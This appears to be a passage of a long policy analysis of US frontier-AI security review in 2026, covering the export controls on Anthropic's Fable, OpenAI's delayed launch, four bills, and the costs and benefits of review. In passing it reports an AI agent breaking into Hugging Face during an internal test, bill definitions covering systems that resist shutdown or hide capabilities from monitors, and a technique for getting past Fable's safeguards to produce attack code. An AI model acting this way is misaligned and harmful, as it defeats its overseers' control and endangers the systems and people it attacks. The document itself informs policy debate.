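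OpenAI may have had other reasons. It sells to the Pentagon and had that relationship to protect, and it may have shared some of the officials' concerns. On 2 June it had proposed compulsory government testing of the most capable models, but under that proposal the developer would still have decided whether to release a model. Altman's remark also makes it hard to believe that OpenAI would have chosen the limited launch on its own.

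Commerce's action against Anthropic resembled a product recall, because the public had already begun to use Fable. OpenAI held its model back before general release, which is closer to waiting for a licence. Neither company went through the review that Order 14409 describes, because the agencies had not yet set it up.

### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also tell a single company by letter that a particular transaction needs one. A letter is fast and can stay private, so other developers may not know exactly what the government has prohibited, or why.

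Export law also applies to some transfers inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a visiting French colleague, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States are normally exempt, so nationality alone doesn't determine whether a licence is needed.

The rule works fairly well for a laboratory that already knows the status of its few dozen employees, but a chatbot may have millions of users who have given only an email address and a card number. Forrest, a lawyer at Paul, Weiss, attributes Anthropic's complete shutdown of the models to the difficulty of telling who was a foreign national. The company also had to keep the models from its own foreign staff, some of whom presumably helped run them.

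Commerce did not give Anthropic the few weeks' notice that might have allowed it to check documents and keep Fable open to verified Americans. Transformer argues that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. The official's remark that the model had to remain locked down fits this reading, since a measure aimed only at foreigners would have left Americans with access.

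It is doubtful whether export law covers the use of a chatbot. When a customer in Paris asks Claude a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model's parameters stay on a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security has reasoned in the past that a provider of rented computing power ships nothing to the user, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the use of a model. Commerce could reply that an answer can convey controlled technology, such as a working method for breaking into a network. That argument would support a control on certain answers more easily than a control on the whole product.

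The First Amendment raises a separate problem. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before he published encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

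The case for treating a model's parameters as speech is weaker than the case for source code, because people can't read parameters to learn an idea. A model's answers look more like speech, and Americans have some right to receive information as well as to express it. The government can argue that it restricted a dangerous tool because of what the tool does, regardless of the opinions it expresses. That argument would fail if officials made a release depend on what a model says about politics. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers, and points to an earlier Trump order against "woke AI". He doesn't claim that they made any such demand of Anthropic or OpenAI.

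Commerce lifted the controls before a court had ruled on any of this. The settlement gave Anthropic its product back, probably sooner than a lawsuit would have, but it left Commerce free to use the same legal theory against the next developer.

### The argument that this is licensing

Conner makes the fullest case that the government now licenses frontier models. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and contributed to the AI Action Plan, reaches a similar conclusion from a different political position. When he wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in late June, he was about to join OpenAI, which he disclosed. Transformer, an AI policy publication, agrees with them on the main point.

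A government has a licensing system if companies need its permission to release their products, whatever officials call it. This definition is fair as long as it doesn't cover every power to withdraw a product. American car makers, for instance, don't need the safety regulator's approval before selling a new model, although the regulator can later order a recall. Taken alone, the controls on Fable are therefore weak evidence of licensing.

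In June 2026, the government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market and was willing to do so. It is uncertain whether Commerce could do this again if the developer went to court, but a company that needs its revenue now may not want to spend months on a lawsuit.

Developers who saw what happened to Anthropic will treat the next request as a requirement. Conner thinks it certain that OpenAI "took note" of Anthropic's treatment. He is inferring OpenAI's motive, since the company hasn't said it feared the same. But the government's request to OpenAI came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and OpenAI gave up a launch it had wanted. Fear of controls is the most plausible explanation, though probably not the only one.

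Officials then acted as if developers needed their permission. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and OpenAI waited for the department's approval. OpenAI's wait is better evidence of a requirement than Lutnick's post, because politicians choose words loosely.

On these premises, the two leading developers needed permission in practice in late June and early July. Ball also wrote in Hyperdimensional that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. He predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request to release a model as capable as Mythos until they had a safety standard. CAISI could do little to help them write one because its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

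His prediction was too pessimistic. Officials cleared Fable on 30 June and GPT-5.6 on 8 July, without publishing a standard for either. Developers have since released more capable models, including GPT-6 and Fable 5.2. But the complaint about the missing standard is still valid, because a developer that doesn't know the requirements can't build its model to meet them or plan a launch around the review, even if officials usually clear the model.

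Transformer objects that the government made its decision on Fable without a formal test or agreed threshold, and that it disrupted customers everywhere by acting after the release. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting on safety grounds or out of dislike for the company. A published test would have made this easier to check.

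### What defenders can answer

Defenders of the administration can cite the order's clause on licensing as some evidence of Trump's intentions, since it shows that he didn't want to announce a licensing system. But the clause doesn't cover export law, which Commerce used, and it doesn't reduce the consequences of refusing.

They can also say that the controls were temporary. The controls lasted eighteen days, while some regulated products wait years for approval, and this suggests that officials wanted to solve a particular problem. But requiring a developer to get permission is still licensing, even if the permission comes quickly.

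The short duration is a better reason to doubt how much the two cases prove. Both fell within four weeks, shortly after a sudden jump in cyber capabilities and before the agencies had a procedure. The agencies may have been improvising in an emergency, and it would take evidence from later releases to establish that the system is a lasting one.

The best evidence against de facto licensing would be a developer that refused a request, released a highly capable model and suffered no consequences. No such case is publicly known. Meta comes closest. It stayed out of the testing agreements of May 2026, and no penalty has come to light. But its best model was then some way behind the leaders, so officials may have seen little reason to press it. The secrecy of the August framework makes the question harder to settle, because a developer that delays a model after a private conversation with officials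 can announce a later date without mentioning the conversation.

The strongest reply is that a government must be able to act on an urgent risk. If a released model gives criminals a new way into hospitals and power stations, officials can't wait for Congress to pass a law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*.

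Most of the critics accept this. Ball calls the security concerns legitimate, Transformer says a licensing regime may be necessary, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. They object that an official could act by private letter, on evidence no outsider could examine, under a law Congress wrote for another purpose. An urgent risk justifies acting before a full hearing, but it is a poor reason never to publish the grounds or to avoid a court afterwards.

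### Four proposals for a legal power

OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. The plan would make testing compulsory but leave the decision to release with the company. Once CAISI has enough staff and equipment, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

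OpenAI thereby reverses the practice of June 2026, when testing was formally voluntary but a company couldn't safely ignore the officials' conclusion. Ball thinks the choice of agency matters too. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing regime is to have a civilian agency do it, mostly without classification.

The deadline prevents a slow agency from blocking developers' models, but CAISI could let models through untested if it stays as short of money as it is now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan because most of what it needs to work doesn't exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

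Anthropic (2026) went further in the framework it published on 10 June. It wants some way to "block or deter" models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offers legislators a choice of methods. An agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk, and another would require it to ask a court to impose any remedy.

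Anthropic has since turned these ideas into a draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the bill would bar all other agencies from suspending it.

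Anthropic gains from a rule that would have stopped Commerce from acting by letter. But it listed court enforcement as an option two days before it received Commerce's letter, so it didn't invent this safeguard in response. The June framework doesn't include the ban on action by other agencies.

Two bills in the House of Representatives would give the power to a cabinet secretary. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It sets the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for a catastrophic risk. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he finds that such a risk is present or impending.

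The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to allow for it. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. A final order could last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new written finding. He would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and send every order to Congress within three days. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

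Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the same month. It would require large providers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after a "covered incident", so a forecast of danger would not be enough. Covered incidents include a system resisting a shutdown, hiding a capability from its monitors, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

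| | OpenAI's paper | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned public release of a highly capable model | Foreseeable, near-term catastrophic risk | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident outside testing |
| Who decides | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary |
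| Time limit | A deadline for CAISI, which Congress would set | None in the published summary | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None stated |
| Court review | None proposed, as CAISI can't block a release | Before any halt | After a final order, in the federal district court in Washington | In the federal appeals court in Washington, if the company petitions within 60 days |

The proposals would have led to different results in June 2026. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could have published a warning about Fable, and Anthropic could have kept selling it. Under Anthropic's bill, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that a weakness in the safeguards created a near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't have applied, because getting around a model's safeguards causes a covered incident only if the model then does something its developer or operator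 didn't intend.

Of the four, only the FRONTIER Act would have let an official acting alone order much the same 18-day shutdown. He would have had to find, at least provisionally, that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, name the conditions for lifting the order and inform Congress. Anthropic would have known what to fix, but it couldn't have gone to court in time, because the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court would ever review whether the facts had justified it. A model typically stays at the top for seven weeks, and the order would have taken up almost all of that time.

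The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent officials from doing what Commerce did. Federal officials, including the President, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act, and a developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. Officials might get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreigners. An informal request like the one to OpenAI would also be hard to challenge, since the company would have to sue the government over something it had agreed to do. The Kill Switch Act would give the government a new power without restricting the ones Commerce already has.

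The bills also differ on internal use. The FRONTIER Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would apply to it.

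Ball would rather regulate the company than each model. Developers release many models, a dangerous capability gets cheaper to train every few months, and some future models may change daily as they learn. He proposes government-licensed private auditors who would check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. The FRONTIER Act includes such auditors for the largest companies and requires them to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. This system could give officials better evidence before an emergency. Recruiting auditors would take time, though, and at first they would largely check companies against the companies' own standards.

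### Prospects in Congress

None of the four proposals was law in early December 2026. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the old Congress ends on 3 January. Bills that fail to pass by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Lieu's position improved on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, which makes him their fourth-ranking member.

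The FRONTIER Act has stalled over state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. She published an outline on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet released the text. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. More Democrats would like that version, but it would lack the Republican whose support made the original bill bipartisan.

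Lieu would also reject a bill that stops states from going further. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic accepts this only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures in its framework. The companies and the legislators agree more on the need for federal rules than on what should happen to state laws.

Congress has become more interested in AI legislation since the elections. The House has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members and leaders from both parties (Lau et al.). Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, is more optimistic about federal legislation than she was a year ago, partly because state laws have increased the pressure on Congress. Even so, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear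 consensus in early December on what a final bill would contain. Proposals range from incident reports to the permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Democrats will control Congress and Trump the White House. Trump has resisted measures that could hold the industry back, and the FRONTIER Act would also take away some of the discretion his own officials used in June. Given the Democrats' numbers in the Senate, a law before January 2029 probably requires both Republican votes and Trump's consent.

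## The argument that security review slows the United States down

When Trump called off the signing of his AI security order in May 2026, he reportedly feared that it could make the country lose its lead over China. Opponents of review still make that argument. It depends on four claims: review delays releases, a delay harms the developer, the country shares the developer's loss, and foreign rivals don't have to wait. Even if all four are true, the damage could be small, so the size of each effect matters.

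A month before Trump signed the order, Loesel (2026) argued in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, that the planned review was a "bureaucratic bottleneck" that would slow innovation and invite political capture. But he was happy for developers to show their models to CAISI a few weeks before release under existing voluntary agreements, which is about as long as the review Trump later approved. Loesel objects mainly to the government being able to refuse permission, and less to the wait.

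In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the forecasting company Stratfor argued on 30 June that the new limits threatened to slow American innovation and to help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad. A late release can lose foreign sales immediately, but it slows development only if it also delays work on the next model.

### Releases since June 2026

Order 14409 covers access to a model before its release. It doesn't restrict training or a developer's use of its own models, so engineers can build the next model while officials test the previous one.

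The table's dates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). ExecutiveBiz's *Fable 5.1 Now On Claude for Government, Says Anthropic’s Teresa Carlson* dates Fable 5.1 to the beginning of September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers the November release. Kavukcuoglu announced Google's Gemini 4 Argon as "rolling out soon" on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and announced its general release 13 days later.

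| Model | Release | Government's known part | Known wait | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June; off from 12 June; back on 1 July | Export controls after release | 18 days of controls | Government |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, selected partners only; off from 12 June | Export controls after release | 14 days for the first US organisations | Government |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, selected customers; 9 July, everyone | Approval before wide release | 13 days | Government |
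| Claude Opus 5 | July | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Start of September | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Review before release | Not disclosed | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, selected cyber defenders; 13 October, general release | Access before general release | 13 days after the announcement | Google and perhaps the government |
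| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The government may have reviewed the models that have gaps in the table. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the administration nor the companies have to say whether a review took place. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that Astra had gone through one and called the process "productive", but he may have said so out of politeness, since OpenAI will need officials' goodwill for its next model too.

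It can be hard to tell who caused a delay, as with Argon. Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, but in the same announcement it said it was still adjusting the model's safeguards as early testers reported back. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Google's chief AI architect as saying that releasing such a capable model safely "requires a phased approach". Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reported that the wide release would have to wait for both US agencies and Google's partners to finish testing. The government's review can't have added more than 13 days after the announcement. It may also have delayed the announcement itself, if officials already had the model and Google timed the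 announcement to suit them.

Google lost far more time to its own troubles. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but Google later dropped the model. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that in the meantime Demis Hassabis stepped aside as head of DeepMind and several leaders of the Gemini project left. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* also describes months of delays before Argon. OpenAI has also held back a model of its own accord. According to a Digital Trends headline from the autumn, the company cancelled its next model because it "couldn't be trusted to play by the rules".

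The government delayed three models in June, each by less than three weeks, before the order's own review existed. The public record shows no delay caused by review alone since the agencies finished the framework in August, but a company could have agreed to a later date in private.

Part of a review may also add no delay. The blogger thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, calls the first few weeks "mostly 'free'" because developers need them for other work, and adds that many releases feel rushed. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos Preview model from the public for months while it worked on safeguards. On the day Trump signed the order, it offered the model to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. If officials test a model during a period like this,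 they may not delay its public release.

### What a delay costs the developer

The typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks, so a 30-day delay amounts to about 60% of its time there. But the delay shortens that time only if the next leader doesn't have to wait as well. Suppose developer A finishes a model on 1 March and developer B finishes a better one on 19 April. If both wait 30 days, A releases its model on 31 March and B on 19 May, so A still leads for 49 days. If only A waits, it leads for 19 days.

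| | A releases | B releases | A's time at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 March | 19 April | 49 days |
| Review of A only | 31 March | 19 April | 19 days |
| Review of both | 31 March | 19 May | 49 days |

If the government reviews only developer A, A loses 30 of the 49 days of its lead over developer B, or about 60%. If it reviews both, A's lead starts later but lasts just as long. The 60% figure is therefore a reason to treat developers alike, but a much weaker reason to oppose review.

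Even if security review treats all developers equally, delay costs a growing company money, because each month it earns what it would otherwise have earned a month earlier. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter. If all that growth had come from new models, and each had arrived 30 days late, revenue for the quarter would have been lower by about 12%, or roughly $2 billion. This is an upper limit, because some of the growth came from new computing power and from customers who would have signed up for the older models anyway.

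Good evidence that customers switched during the June suspension is hard to find. Many customers had begun using the two models before losing them, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*, and at first only a few got Mythos 5 back. But Anthropic grew 47% in the quarter right after the suspension, and OpenAI, its most obvious alternative, reportedly grew about as much, by nearly 50%. If large numbers of customers had left Anthropic for good, these figures would probably look different.

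The June suspension was an easy test, though. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies can have built much on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A suspension after six months would hurt far more, because customers would have to replace a model their own products relied on.

The suspension also made Fable worse, and the effect lasted beyond the 18 days. Anthropic described its part in what changed, although one press report said that neither side had explained the changes. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable point out flaws in software, and in one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks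 harmless requests more often when people are writing or debugging ordinary code.

That matters to a company that owes much of its growth to programmers. thezvi's *Fable #6* objects that Amazon's supposed attack amounted to asking Fable to "fix this code", which programmers also ask when debugging. A classifier will struggle to block the attack and still allow the debugging. Some of this inconvenience comes from Anthropic rather than the government. The company had launched Fable with a wider safety margin than any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate some users.

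Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expects the stricter safeguards to drive business to China. In posts that thezvi quotes, he argues that American models will become much less useful for defending computer systems, except to organisations on an approved list. While a bank on the list can protect itself, a start-up that sells security tools can't build its product on a model that its customers aren't allowed to use, so it will turn to a Chinese one.

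Since Stamos made that prediction, the developers have made approval easier to get. In November Anthropic said it had expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos, and Google planned to admit hundreds more partners to its own scheme for cyber defenders. These changes help companies that use the models themselves, but they may do less for the start-up in Stamos's example. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Fable 5.2 went to all eligible users on release, so ordinary customers still have a strong American model to choose.

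### From the developer's loss to the country's

A delay to one developer mostly helps its American rivals, so the country loses little. It loses more when customers choose a foreign model or go without one, or when a review of every leading developer delays the best American model for everyone.

Thirty days is a quarter of a four-month lead, the lowest of the recent estimates. Four such reviews would not use up the whole lead, because the delays don't add up. If a developer finishes a model every 90 days and each one waits 30 days for review, the models come out on days 30, 120, 210 and 300 instead of days 0, 90, 180 and 270. Customers get each model 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow.

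Andrew Curran, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, fears that Chinese developers will start closing the gap immediately if every American release has to go through a slow rollout. thezvi replies that OpenAI will work on its next model on the same schedule, so the damage isn't cumulative. A two-month delay would reduce a nine-month American lead to seven months.

Thezvi's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends on his estimate of a nine-month lead, which is at the high end. If the lead is four months, a two-month delay would cut it in half. Curran could also be right if the delays grow with each model, which would happen if developers finished models faster than officials could test them.

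Suppose developers together finish a covered model every 20 days and each test takes 30 days. Two teams of testers can keep up, but with only one team, each model has to wait for those before it to be tested.

| Model | Finished on day | Total wait with two teams | Total wait with one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 20 | 30 days | 40 days |
| 5th | 80 | 30 days | 70 days |
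| 10th | 180 | 30 days | 120 days |

With one review team, the tenth model in line waits four months. The order wouldn't prevent this, because it limits the government's access to 30 days but doesn't limit how long a developer may have to wait for that access to begin.

These numbers are plausible. The list of releases since June, which is incomplete, includes seven new models in five months, or about one every 25 days. This counts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one, since they are the same model with different safeguards. A single team that spent the full 30 days on each model would fall behind. CAISI, the most experienced civilian tester, is small and short of money. The NSA has far more money, but nobody outside it knows how many models it can test at once. Anthropic has promised to supply staff and computing power for government testing, which should shorten any queue but would make the testers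 more dependent on a company they test.

Release dates so far show little sign of a review backlog. Fable 5.1 came out about 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about 10 weeks after that. If reviews were taking increasingly long, these intervals should have grown. But two intervals from one company are weak evidence, and it isn't known whether the government reviewed either model.

A late release can also slow development indirectly. The developer waits longer for the revenue that funds its next model and learns later from customers what mistakes the current one makes. Engineers who spend a month answering officials' questions can't spend that time training models. The developer would lose more time if the August framework also limits its staff's access to the model during the review. These effects could turn a fixed delay into a growing one. They are probably small for a company with $100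 billion in the bank and larger for one that depends on its next launch.

Meanwhile the models that developers use internally will keep improving, and Curran expects the gap between these and the public ones to widen. A measure based on released models would then understate what American companies can do. Customers would still have to use older models, but a smaller lead in published scores wouldn't necessarily mean a smaller lead in research. Some Chinese progress also comes from copying the outputs of American models, which outsiders can't do before a model is released.

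### Whether Chinese developers have to wait

No American review can hold back a model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download. According to Anthropic, a Chinese model could already do what worried officials about Fable 5. When Anthropic gave Amazon's examples to several other models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration of an attack, as did Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is right, the controls kept an American product off the market for 18 days over a capability that was available from a Chinese company the whole time.

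Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and it chose which tests to publish. Officials could answer that the examples in Amazon's report were only a sample of what the technique might produce, since Fable had far more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards than Kimi K2.7 did. Anthropic says the technique didn't reach those abilities. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders must rely on the company's account.

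The problem will get worse as Chinese models improve. In June thezvi expected open models to reach the level of Mythos within a year or so. Once a Chinese open model does, delaying an American model of that level protects nobody, because attackers can use the Chinese one. It would make sense to review only American models that are clearly more capable than any already available for download, and the threshold for review would then have to rise every few months.

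Curran thinks Washington will eventually restrict or ban Chinese models to protect American companies' business. thezvi doubts that this follows, though he thinks a ban could happen for other reasons, such as fear of hidden backdoors. He also thinks a ban would stop most commercial use but not a determined individual. A ban would not help American sales abroad, which Stratfor worries about.

But Chinese developers face a review too. Since 2023, Loesel explains, Beijing has required generative AI services for the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The register began in 2022 as a simple list of algorithms. It gradually became a licensing system as regulators started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its answers to political questions.

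Loesel tells this story as a warning about where American review could lead, but differences between the two systems weaken it as a prediction. China's assessments were compulsory by law, while the American order is formally voluntary, and Chinese regulators don't have to defend their decisions before independent courts. The Chinese case also counts against the claim that review cripples an industry, since Chinese companies have produced the world's strongest open-weight models under a stricter system than the American one. However, they might have done even better without it, and the Chinese rules apply to services for the public in China, so a company can probably publish a model for foreigners without waiting for the same approval.

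Foreign customers may not always have access to new Chinese models, however. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was holding talks on restricting foreign access to Chinese AI. The talks may not lead to a rule, and a rule would hurt companies such as Moonshot, which win users abroad by giving their models away. A company in Jakarta that already runs Kimi K3 could keep using it but might never get the next version. If Beijing did restrict access, foreign customers tired of waiting for American models would have fewer alternatives, and American developers would lose fewer sales because of delays.

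The claim that foreign rivals don't have to wait is true only of this review, because American export controls on chips slow Chinese developers too. People familiar with Moonshot expect its next major model to come six months late in the worst case, which would be a much longer delay than 30 days on the American side.

### Customers who can't count on access

Customers plan for possible long delays as well as the average one. Suppose one review process always takes 20 days, while another takes 10 days nine times out of ten and 110 days otherwise. Both average 20 days. Under the first, a hospital that wants to install a new system in spring can wait 20 days for the model it needs. Under the second, it has to prepare for a delay of almost four months, for example by paying for a second supplier even if the long delay never happens.

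In June, nobody could tell which kind of review this was. The Commerce Department's controls took effect immediately. At the end of the month, OpenAI was still waiting for full clearance for GPT-5.6, which it expected in the coming weeks, and the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to Fable's return, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 could return within days*. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to a report that thezvi quotes. Customers who wanted the model would have had to convince officials without knowing what criteria those officials used.

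The August framework could have ended this uncertainty. Shortly before the agencies finished it, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what companies were waiting to learn, including how the review would work and whether it was really voluntary. But the framework stayed secret, and the White House wouldn't say when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Developers have since learned more in private meetings, but their customers haven't, even though TechTarget notes that AI launches are planned months ahead and tied to customers' own projects.

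Foreign customers have the most reason to worry. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. The order's examples of organisations that should get help with early access are all American. A hospital in Lyon may run the same software as one in Kansas but wait longer for the tool that finds flaws in that software. In June, thezvi assumed that early access would go almost entirely to Americans and called this a big problem.

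The natural response for other governments is to rely less on American companies. Reddy, writing from an Indian perspective in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, says that American control over who gets the best models adds to the debate about AI sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the AI it depends on. A commenter on thezvi's post wrote that Europe and Taiwan would have "very different incentives" if only Americans could use the best model. The commenter added that about half of the leading AI researchers aren't American. Some of them work for American companies, and Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to its models in June.

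There are good replies to this argument. The interruption was short, and users worldwide regained access to Fable on the same day. A government that wants its own frontier model would have to spend many billions of dollars on something that might still be worse than what it can buy. A review before release also disrupts customers less than what happened in June, because they have not yet built products on the model. TechTarget suggests that many businesses would accept a modest delay in return for better security.

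None of these replies gives the customer in Lyon a date. Foreign governments can also reduce their dependence without matching Fable, by requiring their agencies to keep a second supplier or to run an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, as a reserve. Such a requirement can last for years after the 18 days that prompted it. Stratfor's warning about foreign sales is most convincing here, but proof would have to come from contracts that American companies lose, and three weeks in June are too short a period to judge by.

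Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a legally defined review process. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI, described the approvals for GPT-5.6 as "CFIUS-but-for-API-access". CFIUS is the committee that examines foreign investments in American companies for security risks, and an API is the connection through which businesses use a model. In both processes, officials decide case by case and mostly in secret. But Congress gave CFIUS its powers by law and set deadlines of 45 days for a first review and normally no more than another 45 for an investigation, while OpenAI had no such deadline in June.

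*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) makes another comparison, with car safety. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards, so a carmaker knows the standard while it is still designing the car. De Mooy's example of encryption has the same advantage, because export rules named the key lengths that needed a licence. AI is harder. Anyone can look up a key length, and engineers understand the danger that a crash test measures, but an AI developer may not know how good its model is at breaking into networks until it has finished training it. Testers may also discover a kind of attack that no standard mentions. Officials therefore can't publish a complete standard in advance, but they could still promise every developer an answer by a certain day.

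## The argument that security review strengthens the United States

Supporters of security review think a delay of a few weeks can benefit the country more than the lost sales hurt it. They say that review gives defenders a head start, shows the government the threats it faces, wins customers' trust and prevents accidents that would cause much longer delays. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for some is much better than for the rest.

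### A head start for defenders

An AI model that finds software flaws can help attackers break in, but defenders who get it early can fix the flaws first. The best test of this idea so far is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic started it in April 2026, two months before Trump signed Order 14409, so its results are evidence about early access, not government review.

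Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company later rounded the total to about 50. Another 150 or so joined in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

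Mythos Preview found flaws that people and testing tools had missed for years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. The programs' maintainers have fixed both.

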